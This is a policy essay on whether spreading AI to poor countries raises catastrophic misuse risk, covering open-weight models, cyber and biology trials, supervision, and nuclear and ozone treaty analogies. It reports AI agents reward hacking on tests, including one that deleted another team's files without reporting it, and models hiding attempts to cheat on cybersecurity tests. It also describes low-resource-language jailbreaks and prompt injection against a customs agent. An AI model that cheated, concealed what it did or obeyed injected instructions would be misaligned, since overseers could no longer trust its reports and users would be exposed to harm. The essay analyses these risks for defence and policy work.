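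Models like Kimi K3, the base for K3.1 Pro, are free to download but need expensive hardware to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which is the memory of about ten data-centre processors. Those would cost roughly $400,000 at the price used earlier. Such hardware is scarce in most of the world. Since 2022, 72% of global AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Donating processors to a poor country therefore adds more to what people there can do than donating a copy of the weights.

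An attacker has other ways around this obstacle, such as renting processors by the hour or settling for a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

The price of using AI is also falling fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, answering questions from a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Costs fall about 75-fold a year just after a level of performance is first reached, and about fivefold a year two years later. They warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what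 AI costs in practice.

If prices fall at the average rate, a donor who pays 90% of the bill gives users a price they would otherwise get in about 11 months. This limits both the benefit and the harm of a subsidy.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their hosted models in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A programme that opened hosted access in such a country would reach many people who had none. But determined attackers are the least likely to depend on such a programme, because they can already disguise their location or download a model.

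Some governments seem to have drawn the same conclusion. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep AI's hacking abilities from malicious actors.

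### What the models add to an attack

Wide availability would hardly matter if the models were no use to attackers. For hacking, they clearly are.

AISI tests models on simulated computer networks. In April 2026 a model got through the institute's small, weakly defended network for the first time. AISI then built harder ones in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and its designers did not plant a way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised it in every completed run, without human help. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168.

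The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but reports no success against fully hardened targets.

AISI ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so a donor who pays for ordinary GPT-6.2 Astra accounts is providing something much less useful to a hacker than the versions AISI tested. However, if open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, one with similar hacking skills will appear around the middle of 2027, and anyone will be able to switch off its safeguards.

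Open-weight models can already do real damage. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet delivered to users into working exploits for six unpatched releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that criminals gain most from running such a model privately, because it can help at many stages of an attack and no provider monitors its use. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, sees a wave of critical software flaws disclosed in October 2026 as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise.

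All this helps attackers, but stealing a database or crashing a company network is very far from causing 10 million deaths. To kill that many people, an attacker would probably have to disable power, water or hospitals across many countries and keep them down while engineers tried to restore them. No test has shown that a model can do this.

The evidence is thinner in biology. Active Site, a research organisation, ran a randomised trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They attempted practical tasks resembling parts of the work of producing a virus. Half could use AI models and the internet, and half could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, so AI made no measurable difference to the main result.

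People with AI did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The gap was largest for growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI reducing a novice's chances of success by about a quarter or more than doubling them.

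In a trial by Scale AI and SecureBio, which test models for dangerous abilities, novices solved biology problems at a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and on some tests they beat experts. The most likely explanation for the difference between the trials is that AI helps people much more with knowledge than with manual skills, such as handling a cell culture without killing it.

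Both trials used models from 2025, and today's are considerably better, so neither puts an upper limit on the current risk. But they suggest that aid would help a would-be bioterrorist more by providing months of supervised laboratory training, which teaches practical skills they can't download, than by providing a chatbot subscription, since free models supply the same facts. AI programmes rarely offer such training, though a combined AI and biotechnology programme might.

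### Where serious misuse comes from

AI companies publish reports on people they have caught misusing their models. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November it reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few. Anthropic doesn't serve China, so the group had got around that restriction.

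OpenAI's June 2025 report covered ten operations. Four probably came from China, and others had links to Russia and Iran. One, a scam offering fake jobs, probably came from Cambodia, which the UN counts among the least developed countries. Misuse evidently happens in poor countries too, but a job scam has little to do with global catastrophe. In these reports, the hackers with the most ambitious targets tended to work for capable states or established criminal groups, which have their own money and engineers and no obvious need for a development programme.

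The reports are weak evidence for much more than this. A company sees only what happens on its own service, so its reports don't cover anyone running GLM-5.3 on their own hardware. It can report only the misuse it detects, which may come from the more careless users, and it chooses which cases to publish. Investigators infer an attacker's location from clues such as language and working hours, which a skilled attacker can fake. The reports also rarely give the number of users in each country. If Africa hardly features, one reason may be that fewer Africans have accounts, and a programme that added millions of users would change that.

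### A worked estimate

The expected number of successful attacks a programme adds each year is roughly:

*added users × share with intent × added chance of success × share not stopped by safeguards*

"Added users" are people who would not otherwise have had such a model. "Intent" means a serious wish to kill on a massive scale. The "added chance of success" is how much the model raises a person's chance of success over a year, compared with the tools they already had. Every figure in the table is an assumption. The share with intent is Bostrom's guess of one person in a million, which he thinks could be too low.

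| Programme | Added users | Share with intent | Added chance of success | Share not stopped | Added attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model with supervision | 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 1 in 1 million |
| Unsupervised local model, with no other source | 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Unsupervised local model that 99% of users could have got elsewhere | 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 1 in 10 million |

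If a successful attack would kill 10 million people, the three programmes add 10, 100 and 1 expected deaths a year. A health project that reached 100,000 people could plausibly save more lives than that. In this example, safeguards change the expected deaths by a factor of 10 and existing availability by a factor of 100. Supervision therefore matters most when the model is hard to get elsewhere.

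The 10% in the first row comes from an optimistic reading of the evidence. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and if each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, at least one in ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time. Monitoring and closing accounts are supposed to prevent those repeated attempts, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Without such measures, the risk in the first row would be about six times as high.

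The formula also treats intent and added access as unrelated, which probably exaggerates the risk. People who badly want to do mass harm have the most reason to find a model themselves, so few of them would be among a programme's added users. But the added chance of success is close to a guess. If the model raised a trained biologist's chance of success by 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 10,000, every result involving such people would be 100 times higher.

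### Where aid does add risk

Most current aid programmes add almost no misuse risk. This is true of programmes that provide hosted services already on sale, narrow applications such as crop advice, or open-weight models that have been free for months. Providing a large pool of processors adds more risk, since many people lack hardware. But checks on users would remove most of the pool's appeal to attackers, who could rent processors elsewhere with less scrutiny.

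Aid can add more risk when it provides a model that the developer has withheld from general release. No free substitute exists, so every user is an additional one, and the model may help an attacker far more than anything on the market. Suppose a donor arranged for a ministry to hold the weights of such a model, that 50 engineers could use it without supervision, and that it gave anyone with intent an added 1 in 100 chance of success. By the formula, the engineers would add an average of one attack every two million years. Suppose also that each year there is a 5% chance that someone steals the weights and publishes them, after which a million people could run the model. The risk of theft would add an average of one attack every 2,000 years, a thousand times as many as the engineers would.

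So the danger comes almost entirely from theft and depends little on whether the recipients are honest. Vetting all 50 engineers would therefore reduce the risk much less than protecting the server. The same would be true in a rich country, though a ministry without a computer security team is an easier target than a company that has guarded its weights for years.

Hosted access to a withheld model is much safer, because the weights stay with the developer. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, which it first offered only to trusted defenders of critical software. If a donor helped a poor country's security team join such a scheme, an attacker might still bribe a team member or steal a password, but the developer could notice the misuse and cut off the account. The extra risk would also be temporary, because on the present trend a free model with similar hacking skills would follow in six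 or seven months.

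## Whether adoption leaves the world more exposed or better defended

A country that adopts AI can endanger others even if nobody in it means harm. Its hospitals, banks and power companies exchange data with foreign ones, so a failure may spread abroad. But its scientists and engineers may spot a threat that everyone else has missed. Which effect is larger depends on how its efforts combine with those of other countries.

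### Dikes and asteroids

In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low, round island divided into wedges, where each owner builds the dike along one stretch of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so if nine owners build to three metres and the tenth builds to one, everybody has one metre of protection. Hirshleifer called this a weakest-link good. A best-shot good depends only on the most successful effort. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett gives the example of deflecting an asteroid, where one successful mission saves every country and a weaker second mission adds nothing.

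If x₁ to xₙ are the efforts of n countries, then:

*weakest-link protection = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)*

*best-shot protection = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)*

Adding a country to a group can never improve a weakest-link good, which depends on the weakest member, or damage a best-shot good, which depends on the strongest. But a country whose banks and power stations are online is already in the group. Adopting AI makes its defences stronger or weaker, and refusing to help it doesn't remove it from the group.

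The distinction also affects where a rich country should spend its money. To defend against an asteroid, it would do better to improve its own rocket. On the island, the nine careful owners gain nothing by raising their own dikes further and would do better to pay to raise the tenth. Smallpox was like the island, since the virus could return to any country as long as one still had it. Rich countries that had long been free of the disease therefore had good reason to pay for vaccination in poor ones. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

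In cyber defence, finding flaws in software used worldwide is close to a best-shot good, because whoever finds one can tell the maker, who then repairs it for everyone. Installing the repair is closer to a weakest-link good, because an attacker who gets into one neglected computer can often reach others on the same network. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 showed both features. It spread to about 150 countries through a Windows flaw for which Microsoft had issued a repair two months earlier, and one British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, halted most of the spread by registering a web address that the malicious program checked before it ran. The attack badly disrupted British hospitals, which shows that rich countries can have weak links too.

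Early warning of an outbreak depends on whether the first patients live where someone is monitoring for outbreaks, so it fits neither formula. The best laboratory in Norway can't detect a virus that is circulating only in Botswana. If good laboratories cover 60% of the places where an outbreak might begin, extending them to 70% cuts the chance of a late warning from 40% to 30%, which benefits every country.

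Supervising AI agents, systems that plan and act with little human involvement, is most like the dike, because one unsupervised agent can harm people who supervise theirs carefully. The effect of adoption depends on who does the supervising. If 50 governments use agents hosted by the same company, that company supervises all the agents, and a 51st government adds no new supervisor unless it downloads a model and runs its own.

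### Who can supervise these systems

In 2024, 59% of UN member states, or about 114 countries, had no national AI strategy, and there is little sign of rapid improvement. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that less than a third of developing countries had one.

Whether a country has an AI strategy is a crude measure of its oversight. Some strategies are mostly plans to attract investment, and a country without one may have a competent data regulator or banking supervisor. Rich countries have stronger oversight than poor ones, but it is still weak, and their strategies may overstate their expertise. According to the Panel, most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid change in AI and adapt their rules. Nobody has yet turned human oversight of AI agents into a requirement that an inspector could measure, and putting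 a person at the end of a process doesn't automatically improve the result.

The Panel's November 2026 brief on capacity-building found that AI performs much worse in many underrepresented languages, according to UNIN, and that people can get round safety protections more easily in some languages with little digital text. The affected languages range from African languages to Caribbean creoles, allAfrica reports.

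Poor performance in a language mostly hurts the people who speak it, but weak protections can hurt anyone, because an attacker doesn't need to speak the language. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach machine-translated harmful English requests. When they tried several languages with little digital text, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic, they got harmful answers to 79% of the requests, compared with less than 1% in English. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the Panel's brief suggests that developers haven't fully solved the problem.

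A model's safeguards are thus themselves a weakest-link good, only as strong as they are in the worst-protected language. When Zulu speakers find a gap and report it to the developer, they also protect people who don't speak Zulu. This work needs native speakers and some access to the model but hardly any hardware, so it is probably one of the cheapest ways for a newly adopting country to make others safer.

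The choice of model matters too. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating, or reward hacking, means taking a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without properly doing the job. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

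| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

If a ministry's agents did 1,000 tasks a day like those in the test, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat on about 8 of them and an open-weight model on between 166 and 441. Everyday work probably offers fewer shortcuts than the test, so the real numbers should be lower, but the ratio is worrying for the UN plan, which favours open models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the poor performers. Z.ai and Moonshot are Chinese developers, and a government with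 little money might well choose their free models.

The two worst models are closed, so openness doesn't explain everything. The estimates are also rough, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. A model that does well on one test may do badly on another. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed in 94.3% of cases when attackers had 15 attempts. Gray Swan funds its own public tests, but it sells private ones to AI developers and is working with Nvidia on more benchmarks.

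The results are free, so an official buying an AI system can use them without a laboratory or a computing cluster. Donors could require any project that gives AI agents access to payments, medical records or a power grid to use them too.

### How a local failure could cross a border

A failure in one country's software can damage computers in many others. By the spring of 2017, Russian military hackers had broken into a small Ukrainian software company. In June they used the update system of its tax accounting program, M.E.Doc, to send out malicious code. Foreign companies with offices in Ukraine used the program too. Within hours the code, known as NotPetya, was disabling computers around the world, including those of the Danish shipping company Maersk. An American official later put the total damage at $10 billion, a thousandth of the $10 trillion threshold for a global catastrophe.

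An AI agent could give attackers another way into a computer system. Suppose a customs office uses one to process shipping documents, and a criminal hides an instruction in a document. The agent follows it and sends the criminal the office's passwords. The criminal uses them to enter a payment system that the country shares with four neighbours, then plants code in software that banks in all five countries install. The first step is realistic, since the Panel reports that attackers tricked widely used AI coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

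If a company hosts the agent, it may stop the attack before the passwords leave the customs office. It can notice the strange command, suspend the account and protect its other customers against the same trick, even if nobody at the office saw anything wrong. If the office runs a downloaded copy, its own staff have to notice the attack, and other offices with the same model stay exposed until someone warns them. Once the passwords are out, the host can do little because the criminal no longer needs the agent. Ordinary security then matters more, such as limits on what each password opens and alarms at the neighbouring banks.

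As an invented example, if the attack has four stages and each succeeds one time in ten, one attempt in 10,000 gets through all four. A host that stops nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise pass the first stage lowers the success rate to one in 100,000.

Hosting makes everyone depend on a few companies, however, and supervision can fail even at a leading developer in a rich country with plenty of technical staff. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages, Faisal writes. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later, so the first public warning did not come from the company that knew the most about the agents.

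Other developers' models have similar faults. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model Britain's AI Security Institute tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests in at least some runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The models often did not disclose these attempts when questioned afterwards.

Safeguards can also hinder defenders. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading American models but ran into their restrictions, so they used GLM-5.2, a free Chinese model. A country that relied entirely on hosted models could have the same problem in an emergency. Its security team would benefit from keeping an open-weight model for such work, on a machine isolated from important systems.

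### Mottley's off-switch

At the Bridgetown summit, an interviewer asked Mottley about a kill switch and about whether a leading AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. She said yes to both, and explained that a buyer must be "capable of saying, that's it. No more".

For a hosted service, a kill switch is technically simple. The contract could require the provider to suspend all accounts in Barbados, or only the government's, as soon as an authorised official asked. In the customs example, this would let the government stop every agent in the country while investigators worked out what had happened. It would also cut off any clinic that used the same service, so staff would need another way to do their work.

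The switch would do much less about the attack the interviewer described. An agent that hacks a Barbadian bank may be running in California for a customer in Europe, and closing accounts in Barbados wouldn't affect it. The switch also wouldn't reach copies of open-weight models. The government could order its own ministries to turn theirs off, but criminals would ignore the order. To stop foreign agents, Barbados would need an agreement requiring the provider to act on Barbadian warnings wherever the agent is running. Liability would help, because a provider that had to pay for the damage would have a strong reason to act quickly.

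Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a company might give up the sale rather than accept an emergency clause. Small states would have more bargaining power if they bought together and put the same clause in every contract.

### Who got the defensive models first

A country can use AI to find flaws before attackers do only if it can get a good enough model in time. The main test of this in 2026 was Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview. Its partners in April included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Fortune (2026). All nine are headquartered in the United States. About 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access.

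In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners, each of which first had to meet the company's security requirements. They came from more than 15 countries, including India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to the Free Press Journal. 9to5Mac (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Samsung and NATO were among them. The Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reports that a small number were Indian organisations whose names remain secret.

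India is the only named country that is poor by UN standards, and it has a large software industry. Even if the full list ran to 20 countries, about nine in ten UN members would have had no organisation in the programme. The security requirements are reasonable, given how much damage a stolen model could do, but they tend to exclude those with the weakest defences.

Exclusion matters less than these numbers suggest, because finding flaws in common software is a best-shot good, meaning that the most successful effort determines how much everyone benefits. The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) names Mozilla among the defenders that used the model to repair their software before anyone could exploit it. A clinic in Malawi that uses Mozilla's Firefox browser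 gets those repairs free without taking part in Glasswing.

But the clinic has to install the repairs. Anthropic says progress now depends on how fast people can verify, disclose and repair flaws, rather than how fast they can find them. Publishing a repair also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. AI makes that comparison easy, as the Firefox exploits built with GLM-5.3 showed. A rush of repairs therefore protects people who update quickly but temporarily endangers those who don't. If the clinic updates every three months, a published flaw stays open there for about 45 days on average.

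The programme also had a gap that more partners of the same kind wouldn't fill. Large technology companies have good reason to check software that the whole world uses, but little reason to check a program like M.E.Doc, the tax software that one government required every business to install. A national security team with a capable model could check local software that nobody else will, and NotPetya shows that foreigners would benefit too. This is a better reason to give poor countries access than the chance that they would find flaws in Windows that Microsoft missed.

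Foreign defenders also have to rely on the supplier's government as well as the supplier, because the government can cut off their access. Leicht and Phillips-Robins report that in June 2026 the American government banned access to Mythos worldwide over fears about cyberattacks, then lifted the ban at the end of the month. Partners abroad who had joined in early June presumably lost a tool they had barely begun to use. The White House had also reportedly held up a wider rollout, partly because officials worried about a shortage of compute.

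Access had widened somewhat by late 2026. In November, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, which organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply to use, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. A national response team in a poor country could be eligible, but most low-income countries have no such team.

### Weak cryptography and slow states

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. No software update from Mozilla can fix these weaknesses everywhere. The companies didn't name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They see no immediate danger to the public and say the weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both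 companies plan to finish their own move to those standards in the first half of 2027.

The companies told the American government before they told the public. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their own move. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use. A state without close ties to the United States had to start from a public statement that did not specify which algorithms to replace first.

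Encryption between two computers is a weakest-link good, because they can use only a method that both support. Suppose a bank in London has changed to the new standards and a central bank elsewhere has not. The London bank can keep the old method for that connection, which leaves the connection open to attack, or refuse it and lose contact. If most of the world changes quickly, the slow states will probably have to choose between insecure links and isolation.

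Replacing encryption algorithms is slow even for rich governments. A 2022 White House memorandum set 2035 as the goal for the American government's own systems. Officials have to find every program, bank card, satellite link and identity document that uses an old algorithm, and some equipment can't run the new ones at all. If, for example, someone else rediscovered the weaknesses by the end of 2027, a country that finished switching at the end of 2030 would be exposed for at least three years. An attacker can also record encrypted messages today and read them later, so even a prompt switch won't protect secrets already sent.

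Adoption could help here. The new standards are public and free, and AI coding agents can search a government's software for old algorithms and propose replacements. A ministry with ten programmers might finish years earlier if it also had a subscription to such an agent. Ordinary hosted models can do this work, so the ministry wouldn't need access to a restricted one. But people must still check the results, since a faulty replacement could lock a country out of its own payment system, and the government would still have to pay for the new equipment.

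### Omicron and the price of a warning

Scientists in southern Africa alerted the world to the Omicron variant of Covid in November 2021. Laboratories in South Africa noticed that a common Covid test was failing to detect one of the virus's genes in an unusual number of samples, while scientists in Botswana were finding strange genetic sequences in samples from travellers. South Africa reported the new variant to the World Health Organization on 24 November, and two days later the organisation named it Omicron and declared it a variant of concern.

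Both countries had built this ability through decades of research on HIV and tuberculosis, much of it with foreign money, and through a network of laboratories that South Africa had set up in 2020 to read the virus's genes. The machines mattered less than having people who could recognize an abnormal result and had someone to report it to.

Foreign governments responded with travel bans. Britain stopped flights from six southern African countries within a day of the public announcement, and the United States barred most travellers from eight countries from 29 November. Dutch officials then found the variant in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa had reported it. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans amounted to punishing the country for its skill at genetic sequencing, and Guterres called them "travel apartheid". Tulio de Oliveira, who led much of the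 work, warned that the loss of flights was delaying chemicals his laboratories needed to continue.

The warning gave hospitals and vaccine makers a few extra weeks, and other countries had spent little on it. It didn't stop Omicron, which was the dominant variant in Britain and the United States by the end of December.

Other governments also learned from the bans that a country may do better to keep quiet. The same could happen with AI. Suppose a health ministry discovers that criminals have taken over its agents and are using them to attack a neighbour. If it reports this, foreign banks may cut their connections and the model's provider may suspend the whole country, so an official might prefer to say nothing and hope to fix the problem. Donors can make reporting more attractive by promising in advance that a prompt report will bring technical help and that any restrictions will be narrow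 and temporary. Such a promise requires very little of donors until someone needs it, but governments broke similar expectations in 2021 when their own voters were frightened.

### When access becomes defence

An AI model starts to protect a country when someone has the job of using it to defend particular systems and the authority to repair the flaws they find. Without such a person, the model is one more program for attackers to exploit. A list of 200 flaws in a power company's software is useless if the company has nobody to repair them. Gill said in a statement published by the United Nations that AI's benefits "land where institutions, skills and data already exist". In India, for example, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for a form of blindness caused by diabetes. According to the Panel, it saved thousands of patients' sight in combination with an existing care network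 that made sure they got treatment.

Donors could afford to staff computer security teams in poor countries. If a national team costs $1.5 million a year, giving one to each of the world's roughly 25 low-income countries would cost about $38 million a year, or $150 million over four years, which is 5% of the proposed $3 billion fund. The teams would need hosted access to good models, and probably some restricted access once they could protect it. They would mainly install updates, replace old cryptography, check local software and answer calls from foreign teams about attacks. If donors paid only for AI agents that processed customs forms faster, the same countries would have more ways in for attackers and no team to detect them.

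Most adoption has little effect on global catastrophic risk in either direction. A careless customs office is much more likely to cause a regional crisis than 10 million deaths, and a good national team can't make a frontier developer's agents safe. An adoption programme that includes security work probably leaves the world slightly better defended, because it strengthens the weakest parts of defences that all countries already share. A programme that puts unsupervised agents in charge of payments or electricity probably leaves the world more exposed.

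Defenses against biological threats need to start earlier than software defenses. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest that a few weeks' head start may have been enough for software defenders with Mythos, whereas vaccines, stocks of protective equipment and disease monitoring take far longer to prepare. South Africa's laboratories took years to develop. A donor who waits for proof that a model can help design a pandemic will be too late to build similar laboratories.

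## Whether sharing technology wins support for common rules

Supporters of diffusion expect governments that stand to gain from AI to accept limits on it more readily. AI agreements are too new to test this, but governments have traded technology for restraint before, over nuclear power, the ozone layer and influenza. A country can join such a bargain without obeying it. Obeying may mean spending money or accepting less security for decades, and some governments sign because they expect nobody to check.

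A high compliance rate can overstate a treaty's effect, since many countries promise only what they would have done anyway. If 180 of a treaty's 190 members never wanted the weapon it forbids, only the behavior of the other ten can show whether the treaty worked.

### Reactors in return for giving up the bomb

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970, contains the best-known bargain of this kind. Members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and all members agree to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for that purpose. About 190 states have joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

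Scholars disagree about whether civilian nuclear assistance caused nuclear weapons to spread. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) collected more than 2,000 agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000 to share nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. In statistical tests, countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to build a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. This was true even of help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. Fuhrmann concludes that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

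India is one of Fuhrmann's case studies. In the 1950s Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, later named CIRUS, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS and called the test a peaceful explosion.

Four scholars responded to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). One of them, Matthew Kroenig, has linked proliferation more narrowly to the sharing of bomb designs and the technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Fuhrmann's correlation could also arise because governments that already want a bomb have good reason to seek civilian nuclear help.

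Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, compared countries that were running or building nuclear power reactors with countries that were not, using annual country data from 1954 to 2000.

| Country's situation | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| No power reactor running | 0.25% | 5,606 |
| Power reactor running | 0.17% | 592 |
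| No power reactor running or under construction | 0.20% | 5,418 |
| Power reactor running or under construction | 0.51% | 780 |

The high rate in the last row, 0.51% of 780, represents only four weapons programmes. One of them, Iran's, began while work on the country's reactor had stopped. After accounting for wealth and industry, Miller found that a nuclear power programme multiplied the odds of seeking a bomb by 1.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Taken at face value, that effect would raise a country's chance of starting a weapons programme within 30 years from about 6% to about 8%. A strong industrial base multiplied the odds by about seven. Miller admits that with so few cases the tests have limited statistical power, so they can't rule out a modest effect.

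Fuhrmann and Miller can both be right, because they measured different things. Miller left out research reactors such as CIRUS, while Fuhrmann's data include more than twenty countries that signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power station. Miller also cites research that links the IAEA's technical aid on nuclear fuel to weapons programmes. Skills and research equipment probably make a bomb easier to build, while a full power programme also brings inspectors and dependence on foreign suppliers.

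### Why dependence mattered

Miller has some evidence for both restraints. In 60 declassified assessments, American intelligence agencies underestimated a country's nuclear weapons programme 15% of the time if the country also had a nuclear power programme and 52% of the time if it didn't. The United States was also about three times as likely in any year to impose sanctions on a country seeking a bomb if that country had a nuclear power programme.

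Taiwan shows how dependence can restrain a government. It started a nuclear weapons programme and then, in the 1970s, a nuclear power programme that ran on American fuel. When the United States demanded changes to its nuclear work in 1977, most Taiwanese officials at a meeting about the demands said Taiwan had to agree, because nuclear plants would soon provide half its electricity. South Korea faced similar threats from the United States and Canada. Both governments gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s. Miller concedes that these are easy cases, since both also relied on the United States for military protection.

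The conditions on supply came later than the promise to share. The United States didn't require buyers to accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities, including those it hadn't supplied, until 1978. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, to which most of the main exporters belong, adopted the same rule in 1992. Miller calls the old fear that reactors would spread the bomb partly a "self-defeating prophecy", because it led governments to build the safeguards that prevented this. If so, the fairly good record of nuclear power doesn't show that sharing a dangerous technology without safeguards would be safe.

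Some countries joined the treaty and cheated. Iraq was a member when it secretly acquired enrichment technology in the 1980s, and it was probably only a few years from a crude bomb when the 1991 Gulf War ended the work. North Korea joined in 1985 but did not tell the IAEA about its reactors until 1992. By then it had probably made enough plutonium for one or two bombs. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Neither country had a working nuclear power programme that suppliers could threaten to cut off.

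Suppliers have also failed to enforce their own conditions. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived them when it had other priorities.

Shared technology was only one reason countries refrained from building nuclear weapons. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) credits treaties and America's promises to defend its allies, among other barriers. Japan could probably build a bomb quickly. Its nuclear industry has opposed doing so for fear of losing foreign uranium, but Japan also has an American security guarantee and a public that strongly dislikes nuclear weapons. Nobody offers a country comparable protection in return for limits on AI.

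### Paying for substitutes

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then used in refrigerators and spray cans. China and India at first refused to join. Rich countries had caused most of the damage, and their companies owned much of the technology for replacing CFCs. But hundreds of millions of Chinese and Indian families were likely to buy refrigerators in the coming decades, so an agreement without the two countries could have failed.

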